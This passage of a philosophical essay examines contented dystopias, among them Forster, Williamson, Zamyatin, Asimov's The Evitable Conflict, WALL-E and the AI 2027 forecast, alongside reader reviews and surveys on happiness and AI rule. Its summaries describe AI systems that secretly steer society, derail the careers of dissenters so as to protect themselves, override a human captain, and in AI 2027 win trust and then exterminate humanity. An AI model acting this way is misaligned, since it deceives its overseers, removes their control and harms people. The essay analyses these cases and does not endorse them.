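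### The beds fail

The Machine's decay begins with the music, which develops gasping sighs. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee instead, but is told that complaints can only reach it through the Mending Apparatus committee. After a while she stops minding the sighs and hears them as part of the melody. People also complain bitterly about mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and the poetry machine's bad rhymes, then get used to them and forget.

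These few paragraphs bear more directly on the claim that satisfaction is enough than the later catastrophe does. People become satisfied again each time, though what they are satisfied with keeps getting worse. Their preferences are adaptive, like a Delta's, although no one has conditioned these people. If a good future needs only satisfaction, nothing has gone wrong once the complaints stop. That may be right about a sigh in a symphony, but it is harder to believe about mouldy fruit.

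This adaptability has a limit. One day the beds fail to appear, and people can't learn to do without sleep. The Committee calms them by confessing that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Then the light dims, the air turns foul, and euthanasia breaks down. At last the whole communication system goes dead, and thousands of people die from the silence because they have heard the Machine's hum since birth. Vashti crawls over bodies in the tunnel to reach Kuno. He tells her he has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. They kiss, and an air-ship crashes through the city and kills them.

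Forster makes two complaints about life underground, that it is a poor way to live and that it cannot last. The collapse supports only the second. Someone who thinks satisfaction is enough for a good future can call the collapse an engineering failure that spare parts and a few people who understood the whole Machine could have prevented. (Whether fragility is a deeper objection is discussed later.) To test whether the life itself is poor, we have to imagine that the Mending Apparatus never breaks and that Vashti goes on lecturing about Australian music indefinitely.

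Forster clearly thought that this would be bad too. Kuno makes his speech about the hills years before anything stops working, and when he and Vashti weep at the end, they weep chiefly for "the sin against the body". Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* quotes Forster's 1930 remark that the only theme he found worthwhile was two people pulling each other into salvation. If that is the theme, the breakdown mainly serves to get Vashti out of her room, which nothing else would have done. It also biases readers against her earlier life, because few will ask whether her quiet years were all that bad once Kuno has turned out to be right and his mother is dying in the dark.

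### Guardians and surgeons

The humanoids in *With Folded Hands* never break down. Williamson (1947) tells the story through Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids, who finds a new competitor in Two Rivers. The competitor's humanoids are sleek black machines that exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One central brain on a distant planet controls them all. They offer free trials. Underhill's wife, Aurora, worn out by housework and unpaid bills, is radiant after a day with a humanoid that has cooked dinner, done her hair and given their daughter a music lesson. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him that he no longer needs to work.

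Then it becomes clear what people must give up. The humanoids ask them to sign over their property in return for the service, and consider driving too dangerous for human beings. They rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only they can open, and when he asks for door knobs, one of them explains that people don't need to open doors. Earlier in the story, he whistles while he mends the screen on his kitchen door with a hammer and nails, which is almost the only time we see him happy.

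Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. After two wars, the second of which wrecked his planet, he wanted machines that nobody could turn to violence, so he protected their central brain against all human interference. He tells Underhill that the humanoids are good at erasing unhappy memories and any purpose that threatens their mission. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains that this means brain surgery, which removes both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. The humanoids operate on Sledge, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill, terrified that he will be next, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

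His last speech is a problem for any theory that relies on what people report. By the end, when a humanoid asks whether someone is happy, only one answer is safe, so the answer is worthless as evidence. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, treats the story as a warning about well-meant power, and it is a good one. But it tests whether satisfaction is enough only through the people who really are pleased, such as Aurora in the first week and Sledge after his operation.

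Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1920 and 1921, has a case similar to Sledge's. D-503, an engineer who keeps a diary for the Single State, falls in love with a rebel called I-330. When unrest spreads, the government orders every citizen to have an operation that destroys the imagination with X-rays. Officials tie D-503 to a table and operate on him. In his final entry he calmly reports that he has informed on the rebels and watched an interrogator torture I-330, and he is mildly surprised that she wouldn't talk.

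Huxley's Deltas never wanted a different life, but D-503 and Sledge each rejected their society before surgery and approved of it afterwards. If we go by what a person now reports, the later verdict counts and the surgeons did him a favour. Most people will trust the earlier verdict, and there is a decent reason to, at least for D-503, because the operation destroyed the faculty he would need to imagine living differently. That is a reason to think he was a better judge before the operation, but it doesn't yet show that his later life is a bad one. Some of our horror must be at what the surgeons did to a man who was fighting them.

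### Byerley and Calvin

Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) describes comfortable rule without surgery. In the year 2052, four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, run the world economy. Like all robots in Asimov's fiction, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily, because it is always the wisest thing to do.

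Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small errors. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden are behind on production, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid men off. No human can check the Machines' workings, because each Machine was designed with the help of earlier computers, over ten generations. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the extra steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

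He goes to see the four officials who govern the regions. Ching Hso-lin, responsible for the welfare of half the world's population, says pleasantly that his job is largely a sinecure. Madame Szegeczowska of Europe says not much is expected of her, and compares her continent to Greece under Roman rule, which was "a sort of death, but it was restful". Lincoln Ngoma, in the booming Tropics, regards the Machine as a labour-saving device that his people could manage without. Hiram Mackenzie of the North calls it a tool that still needs clever people to ask it the right questions. So two of the four know they don't govern and are comfortable about it, while the other two think they do.

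Byerley discovers that men connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members hate being "the Machine's office-boy". He infers that they are sabotaging the system by ignoring its advice, and he plans to ban the Society and remove its members from every responsible post. Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him that the Machines made the errors on purpose. They notice when an executive tends to disobey, estimate by how much, and slant their next answers so that his disobedience produces the result they want.

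She argues that because the Machines work for everyone, the First Law requires them to protect humanity as a whole. Economic upheaval harms humanity more than anything else, and the most likely cause of a future upheaval is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. The Society is the only threat left, and they deal with it as gently as they can. For example, Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant to a competitor and takes a lesser job in the new plant, and Francisco Villafranca resigns from the canal after a cave-in that kills nobody.

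Byerley objects that the Society must then be right that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic forces it didn't understand. When Byerley says "How horrible!", she replies "Perhaps how wonderful!", because all conflicts can now be avoided for ever.

Calvin's historical point is weak. Bad weather ruined many plans, but the Machines find out who is campaigning against them and arrange for those people to lose their jobs. People also got better at coping with the weather, whereas Calvin herself says the Machines will block anyone who tries to get free of them. She is more persuasive when she says that nobody knows what arrangement would be best for humanity, and that people tend to think whatever they are used to is good. But the arrangements she says the Machines might settle on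 include "a completely caste-ridden society". If they calculated that something like the World State was best, they would take humanity there, and they would prefer not to tell anyone.

The Machines would keep their rule secret because of the First Law. Calvin thinks the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which the Machines cannot allow. A ruler who wants people to be content, and knows they would hate having a ruler, has a good reason to practise covert steering, which means directing a society's choices while its members believe they are making them. Mond doesn't need to do this, because the citizens of the World State know that there are Controllers and don't mind.

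This story suits our question best of the group because its people are healthy, busy and unaltered, and nothing is falling apart. The remaining reasons for horror are the loss of control, the concealment, the treatment of a few hundred or a few thousand discontented men, and the risk. Calvin admits that her whole account is a guess, so someone could share Byerley's horror solely because he doubts that she has guessed right.

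Asimov makes it awkward to side with either Calvin or Byerley. Elsewhere in the same book, Calvin says she thinks Byerley was a robot, so the character who defends human self-government may not be human. Byerley has also just proposed a loyalty oath and "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties", which is harsher than anything the Machines have done. In a March 2026 essay on the story, Deseret News concludes that Asimov leaves the verdict to the reader. That is nearly right, but Asimov gives Calvin the last word and lets her narrate the book.

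### The captain and the corgis

The film *WALL-E* (2008) also has an official who doesn't know that he isn't in charge. Its humans live on the *Axiom*, a luxury starship that left a ruined Earth generations ago, and machines do everything for them. The SF Encyclopedia entry calls their captain a figurehead. The autopilot, AUTO, is really in charge and has a secret order never to go home. When a robot brings back a living plant, the captain points out that the reason for the order is gone. TV Tropes records AUTO's answer as "Irrelevant." AUTO insists that humanity will survive aboard the ship, and the captain shouts back that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live.

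The line is rousing, but AUTO is plainly mistaken, because it is obeying an out-of-date instruction despite new evidence. Anyone would want to overrule it, even someone who cared only about the passengers' comfort. Asimov's Machines are much harder to argue against because they know more than the people they steer. The film is closer to Forster's story, since the passengers have gone soft over the generations without anyone planning it. It is also more hopeful, because they can still stand up and walk off the ship. SF Encyclopedia observes that robots do most of the saving and the humans are incidental, so the passengers still need machines to help them escape their dependence on machines.

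*AI 2027* (April 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, takes the idea of figurehead leaders further. In its "race" ending, an AI called Agent-5 wins the American government's trust in late 2027 by giving excellent advice. The forecasters deliberately give it no hypnotic powers, only extreme skill at ordinary lobbying and office politics. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival later agree to merge their aims in a joint successor, Consensus-1. By 2029 most diseases are curable and poverty has ended. Leaders act out their jobs, while most other people live on a luxurious basic income and enjoy astonishing entertainment. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but trust grows with each week that they don't. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

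After the AI murders the contented public of 2029, it fills office-like rooms with bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". These creatures watch readouts of the AI's achievements all day and excitedly approve of everything. The two groups bear differently on whether satisfaction is enough for a good future, because the people were satisfied for only a year or two, while the creatures might stay satisfied for as long as the AI lasts.

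The forecast leaves open whether they feel anything. Suppose they do, and that they feel delight. An Epsilon in *Brave New World* runs a lift that somebody needs, but these creatures' only work is to approve of things, which satisfies some leftover drive in the AI. Still, the comparison with corgis is less damning than it first sounds, because a corgi's life seems to go perfectly well for the corgi, and hardly anyone regards the breed as a tragedy for wolves. A firm believer in the sufficiency claim could say that an Earth full of happy corgi-people is a good future and that the only crime was the killing. Anyone who disagrees has to find something in the creatures' world that would be wrong even if nobody had died to make room for it.

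### The stories compared

None of these stories describes a society in which everyone stays satisfied and nothing else is obviously wrong. Asimov's comes closest, and it is also the one whose characters cannot agree on whether anything is wrong.

| Story | Are people satisfied? | Do they know who rules? | Can they leave? | Did anyone alter them to fit? | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
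| *Brave New World* | Mostly, with daily help from a drug | Yes, though not what the Controllers really think | Only misfits, whom the State sends to islands | Yes, from before birth | No |
| *The Machine Stops* | Mostly, though they are irritable | Nobody really rules; they worship the Machine | With a permit at first; later only to die, as most believe | Partly: officials kill strong infants and choose who may be a parent | Yes, completely |
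| *We* | Many are, but enough rebel to threaten the state | Yes | No, except for a few who slip past the wall | Yes, by compulsory surgery late in the story | In doubt at the end |
| *With Folded Hands* | Some are delighted; others pretend or undergo surgery | Yes, the humanoids tell them | No; Sledge has fled for fifty years and they have caught up | Only those who resist or stay unhappy | No |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | Mostly, apart from the Society for Humanity | Hardly anyone does, if Calvin is right | Not on Earth | No | No; the errors are deliberate, if Calvin is right |
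| *WALL-E* | Yes, as far as they have thought about it | No; they believe the captain does | Not until the captain defeats the autopilot | Not on purpose; they weakened over generations | Yes; the autopilot loses and they go home |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Most are in 2029; the later creatures approve of everything | They know the AIs could take over, but not that they already have | No | The people, no; the creatures, entirely | Not for the AI, which kills the people |

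## Do most readers recoil, and what do people choose when asked?

A contented dystopia counts against the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future only if its readers judge the society bad. Russell assumed that every normal reader of *Brave New World* would, and people who cite the novel today usually assume the same. The reviews from 1932 are of limited help in checking this, because most of the reviewers were too annoyed with Huxley to say what they thought of the World State.

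### The reviews of 1932

Huxley set out to parody *Men Like Gods* (1923), a novel in which H. G. Wells imagined a scientific utopia with no parliament, no police and no private wealth. Wells said that a writer of Huxley's standing had "no right to betray the future", as Nicol reports, and in 1935 he was still complaining in a letter about a "bitter satire on progressive ideas". He thought Huxley had drawn a malicious caricature of a good society. He was not defending the World State, and could have hated living in it as much as anyone. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, points out that Wells wanted to free people from servile labour and business interests, whereas the World State breeds people for servile labour and trains them to buy things.

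Other critics thought Huxley had picked a silly time to worry about too much happiness. Granville Hicks, a Marxist, began his review by listing war in Asia, bankruptcy in Europe and starvation everywhere, and then asked what Huxley was worrying about. The economist Henry Hazlitt (1932), in *What's Wrong With Utopia?*, conceded with heavy sarcasm that an ideal state might need a little suffering and chaos, but said that the world had probably never been short of either. Both men were objecting to Huxley's priorities, which doesn't mean they thought the society he described was good.

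In *Dr. Huxley and Mr. Arnold* (1932), her review of Huxley's novel, Charlotte Haldane objected to both the genre and the author. She opened by remarking that utopias are far more entertaining to write than to read, then complained that Huxley's great-uncle, the critic Matthew Arnold, had taken demonic possession of him. The poet L. A. G. Strong was describing Huxley's disgust, not his own, when he compared Huxley to a man "standing beside a midden, shuddering and holding his nose".

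A third group did not believe in the future Huxley described. The essayist Gerald Bullett called the book "merely fantastic" as prophecy. G. K. Chesterton said that Huxley already hated the future, and that he differed from Huxley only in not believing in "any such future to hate". In the New York Times, John Chamberlain (1932) advised Huxley, if a static world bothered him, to remember that mutations might happen even among laboratory-made children, and that one Rousseau could send everybody back to the hills. Chesterton and Chamberlain still seem to share the recoil. Chesterton implies that he would hate the World State if he believed in it, and Chamberlain offers its possible overthrow as a consolation.

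Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist, recognised this kind of reply in *Biology and Mr. Huxley* (1932). He wrote that many people who disapproved of Huxley's utopia would say that the biology was all wrong and that it couldn't happen, when the biology was in fact "perfectly right". He admired the book but plainly disliked the world in it. He wrote that such a society has to give up religion along with superstition, great art along with literary criticism, and "the tender and beautiful parts" of ethics along with the hard and ugly ones.

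An early Catholic review of Huxley's novel, signed V.W., is the other clear case. V.W. thought the debate between Mond and the Savage led nowhere and that both men were amoral, since the Savage wants suffering only to sharpen his pleasures and God only as a source of deeper experience. V.W. still preferred the Savage, and wrote that the World State "costs too much, not only aesthetically, but morally too". V.W. objected on the religious ground that its people have gained the whole world by losing their souls, so a reader who doesn't believe in souls can't simply adopt the objection. The headline of Rebecca West (1932), *Aldous Huxley on Man’s Appalling Future*, suggests a similar reaction, though newspaper editors usually write headlines.

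Needham, V.W. and Russell recoiled openly, and two more critics did so by implication. The rest were writing about other things. None of them defended the World State in these remarks, which mildly supports the premise that most readers recoil. But the critics are a poor sample of readers, because they were professional writers working during an economic slump, and some of them moved in Huxley's own circle.

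Praise for the novel is no better as a measure of whether readers recoil from its society. In January 1933, a New Zealand newspaper's list of books, *THE FIFTY BEST*, included *Brave New World* among the year's novels that "linger persistently" in the memory. A reader might remember a novel because its society horrified them, because it was funny, or because of the sex. Needham admired the book but disliked the society, while Chesterton scorned the book and would have disliked the society too. Other readers could find the society appealing whether they loved the novel or found it dull, so sales, prizes and bad reviews can't show how many readers recoil.

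Even Huxley only partly recoiled from the world he imagined. Farrell shows that in essays from the same years, Huxley expected civilization to need eugenics, control by an elite and propaganda to survive. He wrote that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be "the only means for saving humanity from the miseries of anarchy". The vulgarity of mass entertainment repelled him more. He called California "the nearest approach to Utopia yet seen on the planet". He said that after a day of it one began to pine for the slums of Dostoevsky's Saint Petersburg, but he later settled in Los Angeles and spent the rest of his life there.

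### Readers who would move in

Some readers see nothing wrong with the society in Huxley's novel. On Smashboards, a forum for Super Smash Bros. players, one person called it a "nigh-perfect utopia". This reader argued that the absence of art and science is no loss because nobody in the World State misses them. The reader thought Bernard had bad luck in the bottle where he was grown, and that the Savage was a misfit. The reader also compared an Epsilon with a man today who is deep in debt and works three jobs to feed his family. It might be hard to show that the Epsilon is better off overall, the reader said, but it would be ridiculous to call the Epsilon less happy.

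Most of those who replied disagreed. One said that the only reason people don't miss art is that the State has conditioned them not to. The first writer answered that we too have learned to value art and individuality, and asked why individuality should matter more than happiness. Another said that the pain of living drives people on and that they would have no reason to live without it. The first writer suggested that the joy of living might be a reason. The person who defended pain had not read *Brave New World*, and neither had at least one other person in the thread, so some of the recoil from the World State is evidently a reaction to its reputation.

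In one reply, a reader who had written a school essay on the novel called the very concept of the World State "sickening", but added that they weren't sure whether it was a utopia or a dystopia. Russell had a similar reaction in 1932, with a feeling that his judgment didn't fully endorse. A survey that recorded only the feeling or only the judgment would misdescribe both readers.

On Physics Forums, the person who started a thread on Huxley's novel asked why a society in which everyone is happy should be a bad thing. One participant thought the usual response to the book showed a human tendency to value suffering over happiness. Another said they would refuse an alien's offer of bliss in exchange for most of their mind. A third thought abolishing suffering matters much more than adding to happiness, which would presumably make the World State look rather good, and the participants never agreed.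 Threads like these are evidence that some readers don't recoil from the World State, but we can't use them to estimate how many, since people who start an argument on a forum tend to hold the less popular view.

The best-known defence of Huxley's World State comes from Bruno, a character in Michel Houellebecq's novel *Atomised* (published in America as *The Elementary Particles*). He says that everyone who calls that world a totalitarian nightmare is a hypocrite, in a speech reproduced in Biblioklept's *Brave New World Is Our Idea of Heaven* (2011). Bruno argues from what people do that they want control over reproduction, sexual freedom, a cure for old age, quick remedies for sadness, and a quiet death when nothing more can be done. Together, he says, these make the world that "we have tried—and so far failed—to create".

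Bruno has a point, since many people do want most of the things on his list. But he leaves out the parts of Huxley's world that hardly anyone is trying to create, such as starving embryos of oxygen so they grow up content to work a lift. People can want several things a society offers without wanting the society itself. One of Biblioklept's commenters asked who Bruno's "we" is, and the same could fairly be asked of Russell's "every normal reader."

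Polls asking readers whether they would live in the World State are hard to find, if any exist. The website Storgy includes a similar question in a set of classroom questions on Huxley's novel: whether engineered contentment is worth "sacrificing individual freedom and authentic experiences". It gives no students' answers, and the wording would bias them, because few students would tell a teacher that they would happily sacrifice authentic experiences. For now, the claim that most readers recoil rests on anecdote. Most of the anecdotes do describe recoil, and it would be surprising if a proper count reversed that, but nobody knows whether the dissenters are one reader in fifty or one in four.

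If only one reader in fifty approves of the World State, a critic can attribute this to provocation or careless reading. But if one in four approves, anyone whose argument relies on readers' recoil needs to explain why a large minority don't feel it.

A useful poll would describe the society without naming the novel and ask separately whether it is good, whether it is better than the respondent's own, and whether the respondent would move there. People might refuse to move because they would miss their children, or agree because they pictured themselves as Alphas, when most people there belong to the lower castes.

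### Happiness on a questionnaire

Surveys of what people want from life are much easier to find, and at first they seem to support Mond. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich (full of varied and interesting experiences). Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?* reports 3,728 participants. Depending on the country, between 50 and 70 per cent chose the happy life and between 25 and 38 per cent chose the meaningful one, according to the summary in *An Infectious Silver Lining*. Roughly 7 to 17 per cent chose the psychologically rich life.

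This is more striking given how the researchers described a happy life. Their adjectives, which the Swedish study *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life* reused, were "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable". The World State's motto is "Community, Identity, Stability", and Mond could have used the other four adjectives to promote his society.

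But the participants had to pick one life, and picking the happy one didn't require them to give up all meaning. They were also describing an ideal life for themselves in the world they knew, not an ideal society. And between three and five people in ten chose something other than happiness, even though the choice was hypothetical.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Oishi's team asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. The questions and samples differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a dull life bothers more people than the first survey implies.

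In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 people, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) let participants choose how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would like, from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). On average they chose about 70 to 80, with some variation between the goods, according to *How much is enough in a perfect world?*. Many more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness, as Medical Xpress reports in *Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life* (2018). Participants wanted an IQ of about 130 and a life of about 90 years. When the researchers offered an imaginary pill that would keep them young for ever, the median lifespan they chose rose only to 120 years.

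The World State falls short of these standards partly because it keeps people youthful but lets them die at around sixty, which critics seldom mention. It also supplies more pleasure than the participants asked for and much less freedom. The Savage does badly too, because most participants wanted a good deal of freedom but also stopped well short of the maximum there.

Hornsey takes the results to mean that people want happiness, but not to the exclusion of darker experiences. That may be right, but the participants gave only numbers, not reasons. Some may have thought that 100 out of 100 for happiness sounded like mania, and others may avoid the ends of any scale. Participants in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan chose lower levels for themselves than people elsewhere. Hornsey attributes this to traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, which treat apparent opposites as parts of one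 whole. These participants' ideals for society (morality, equality of opportunity, national security and so on) didn't differ from anyone else's. So preferring moderation for oneself may not imply a different view of what a good society looks like, which is the question that contented dystopias raise.

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, asked about being pleased with one's life, which is half of what satisfaction means here. Nearly 13,000 people in 49 countries rated how strongly "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements from a standard life-satisfaction questionnaire. About 97 per cent put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15 per cent put it at the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale themselves but didn't want to be happier. The wording leaves some doubt about what respondents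 meant, because some may have thought that a perfect person would never be wholly satisfied while other people were suffering.

Krys and colleagues also found that ideals of happiness were higher in countries that were richer, more democratic, more individualistic and better educated, even after accounting for how satisfied people were. The best-known contented dystopias come from Britain and America, where people seem to hold relatively high ideals of happiness. So it would be too simple to attribute these readers' recoil to a culture that cares little about being happy.

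These last two studies are consistent with the sufficiency claim. They count against the idea that more happiness is always better, but the sufficiency claim doesn't depend on that idea. A person who wants three-quarters of the possible happiness and gets it is satisfied, so by that claim's standard, a future in which everyone had the moderately happy life they asked for would be good.

### Polls on being ruled by machines

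Asimov's Machines raise the question of whether people would accept a ruler that looked after them well, which surveys have come closer to testing directly. In *Superintelligence survey*, Max Tegmark (2017) invited the public to choose between twelve futures from his book *Life 3.0*, and published the answers of the first 14,866 people. Tegmark is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the survey and campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

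Two of the options, which Conn (2017) describes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, resemble stories this report covers. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is a good thing. The "protector god" is an almost all-powerful AI that makes people as happy as it can. It steps in only when they will still feel in charge of their own future, and it keeps itself so well hidden that many of them doubt it exists. The dictator resembles Mond, and the protector god steers people covertly, much as Asimov's Machines do if Susan Calvin is right about them.

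Tegmark published the preferences as charts, without percentages in the text. Even exact figures would reveal little about the public, because the respondents chose themselves, probably out of an existing interest in AI. The list also includes human extinction, a surveillance state that Conn labels "1984", and a future in which an AI keeps a few miserable people like zoo animals. Someone could pick the protector god because it was better than those and still think it a poor future. The names also make the results harder to interpret, since two of the twelve options have "utopia" in their titles and one has "dictator".

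Comparing only the dictator and the god would be more informative, because it would show whether people object more to being ruled when they don't know about it. Even then, a preference for the god might have nothing to do with secrecy, because the dictator enforces strict rules while the god leaves people feeling that they control their own lives.

More recently, pollsters have asked about government by AI without promising that anyone will be happy. In the autumn of 2025, 41 per cent of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy (Rasmussen Reports, *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025). About half of these supporters felt strongly, and 49 per cent of all respondents were opposed. The sample was 1,496 people, with a margin of error of three points (The Christian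 Post, *Survey*). In the same poll, 36 per cent would let an AI control individual rights, including speech and religious practice, and 35 per cent would give it the world's largest armies to reduce deaths in war (98.3 FM The Word, *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*).

These are large numbers for a proposal that Byerley found horrible. The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the poll, found them alarming and described an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. But the result may reflect opinions of lawmakers more than opinions of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, and linked this to disillusionment with democracy. A voter who is fed up with Congress might back almost any replacement. The opponents'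 answers are just as hard to interpret, because the question didn't say that the AI would be kind or competent, and many opponents may have assumed it wouldn't be.

The wider public is more pessimistic about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 per cent a negative one. About two-thirds said that the government had done too little to regulate it. The survey doesn't show what they would think of an AI that ruled well, because people can expect a technology to turn out badly and still welcome a good outcome.

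### Stable, simple and comfortable

In some countries, most people choose a pleasant, stable and comfortable life on a questionnaire, yet many readers recoil from a society that provides one. Bruno would call this hypocrisy, but there are more charitable explanations.

People fill the gaps in a short description with what they know. Someone who ticks "happy" probably pictures a happy version of their own life, with their own family, friends who chose them, and the freedom to change jobs. Huxley supplies the details himself, and his world lacks most of those things. Preferring happiness to meaning when both are available in the usual amounts doesn't show that a person would accept happiness with hardly any meaning.

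People can like the general idea of a future and still dislike its details, even when nobody has taken anything away. An older telephone poll of 1,001 Americans by Smithsonian magazine and the Pew Research Center found that almost 60 per cent expected technology to improve life in the future, about twice as many as expected it to make life worse. They were less keen on particular inventions, such as driverless cars. Smithsonian magazine's *New Poll Reveals Americans’ Predictions of the Future* concluded that most Americans felt hopeful about this future, but "they just don't want to live there."

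That could mean that the general answers were shallow and people learned what they really thought only when they pictured the details. It could equally mean that strange details, such as children eating chocolate cream beside a deathbed or an Epsilon embryo short of oxygen, put people off things they would have liked. General questions leave out information that people need, but a novelist chooses which information to supply. So we can't conclude from the surveys that readers' disgust is insincere, or from the disgust that the people who ticked "happy" were confused.

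People also answer the two questions from different points of view. Someone who imagines a happy life imagines enjoying it, while a reader of Huxley mostly watches other people enjoy things the reader would find tedious, such as Obstacle Golf and the feelies. A reader can find those pleasures awful and still be glad to have others that suited them as well as these suit the characters. Huxley made his remarks about California as a visitor, and living there seems to have suited him better than he expected.

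The contradiction may also be smaller than it appears, because the people who took the surveys and the people who recoil from the novel are mostly different people. Oishi's participants lived in nine countries, and there is no reason to think many of them had read Huxley. Nobody seems to have asked the same group both what kind of life they want and what they think of the World State. Russell and the forum writer are among the few people known to have had conflicting reactions to it. Russell wanted to approve of it but couldn't, and the forum writer found it sickening but wouldn't call it a dystopia.

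## Which features of these worlds do readers object to?

The World State disgusted Russell and probably most other readers, but few have said which part of it disgusted them. Huxley's novel has many features that could have produced this reaction on their own, so anyone who attributes it to the citizens' ignorance or lack of self-determination first has to account for the others.

A reader who objects only to the castes in *Brave New World* is still objecting to a society full of satisfied people, so the objection may still count against the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future. But the castes may make that reader doubt that the people really are satisfied, or the reader may be condemning what the Controllers did without having a view about the world that resulted. Such a reader also has no objection to a pleasant future without castes.

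### Repairing the World State

We can imagine fixing the World State one feature at a time and ask whether a reader who disliked the original would still object. The answers are armchair judgments, and others may reasonably disagree.

Depriving embryos of oxygen is the cruellest thing in *Brave New World*, since it stops Epsilons from developing abilities they would otherwise have had. But a reader who pities the Epsilon lift operator can also find Lenina's life a poor one, even though her embryo got enough oxygen. Giving every embryo enough oxygen would therefore not remove every objection to the novel's world.

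Readers who object to injustice would be satisfied if the castes were also abolished. Scott Peller, in an essay collected in *Huxley's Brave New World* (Izzo and Kirkpatrick, 2008), notes that the novel is known as an anti-utopia because of its ready-made pleasures, although millions of people do tedious work so that the upper castes can enjoy them. If he is right, many readers hardly notice the castes and would still object to the novel's world without them.

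Some of the technology no longer shocks people. The New Atlantis reports, with heavy irony, the writer George Dvorsky's view that the book "is not the terrifying dystopia it used to be". Techniques that might once have seemed repugnant are now common, and Dvorsky's strongest word for the novel's eugenics was "disquieting". For readers like him, part of the original revulsion was a reaction to novelty that has since worn off.

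The electric shocks hurt babies, so a hedonist can object to them too. If the nurses instead used a painless pill to make children indifferent to books, the scene would upset readers much less, but they could still object that the State picks children's tastes to suit its factories. Fewer readers would mind if the pill made children love books, which suggests that they object partly to the particular taste and only partly to somebody else choosing it.

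Consent is harder to restore, because nobody consents to their own conception or upbringing. The closest case would be a generation of adults who know all about Lenina's life and freely take a treatment that gives them her tastes. This mostly answers the objection that somebody wronged them, but many people would still think they had made a sad choice, as Nozick expected people to think about entering his experience machine. It also works for only one generation, because these adults' children would get Lenina's tastes without consenting to them.

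If the machines under the pillows in *Brave New World* whispered about Schubert, *Othello* replaced the feelies, and Deltas played in string quartets, readers who objected only to shallow pleasures such as Obstacle Golf would have no objection left. Those who objected to conditioning people in their sleep would still object. The change would probably matter most to highly educated readers, which should make them a little suspicious of their own reaction.

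Huxley's satire of popular taste is harder to remove than the pleasures, because it affects how he describes everything. A neutral writer would say that people in the World State enjoy ball games, films and casual sex. But Huxley calls one of the games Centrifugal Bumble-puppy, so readers laugh before they have decided whether anything is wrong.

Huxley's contempt extended beyond games. Farrell describes an essay from about the same time, "The Boundaries of Utopia", in which Huxley argued that some experiences are precious only because a minority enjoys them. He suggested that an egalitarian state would need secret societies, religious sects or even witches' covens, so that people could feel superior to somebody.

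In another essay, "Science and Civilization", Huxley contrasted two kinds of ruler who might use science to remake society. The "humanist" would want people of the best physical, intellectual and moral quality. The "economist" would want as many customers as possible with as few tastes as possible, and Farrell takes the World State to be the economist's version. Since Huxley favoured eugenics of the humanist's kind, he might have withdrawn much of his objection if the Controllers had bred everyone for excellence, which is a repair that many of his readers would find just as repellent as the original. They needn't share his snobbery to dislike his world. But he chose the details they react to, and he chose some of them because he despised popular pleasures. (Some critics have called his use of Shakespeare culturally arrogant, a charge that Paul Smethurst takes up in Izzo and Kirkpatrick's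 collection.)

If the castes, the shocks and the feelies are each enough to make a reader recoil, removing only one won't change the reaction, and the reader may wrongly conclude that the removed feature didn't matter. So we also need to remove all of them together. That leaves healthy, equal people with gentle upbringings and varied pleasures, who don't know that they don't govern themselves. This is roughly the world of Asimov's Machines, which Byerley found horrible and Calvin found wonderful.

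### Pearce's better soma

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks Huxley portrayed engineered happiness unfairly in *Brave New World*. In *Things Go Wrong*, part of an essay on the novel, he points out that the World State fails to make everyone happy even by its own standard. People who run out of soma feel sick because the State hasn't built well-being into their genes, which is what Pearce proposes to do.

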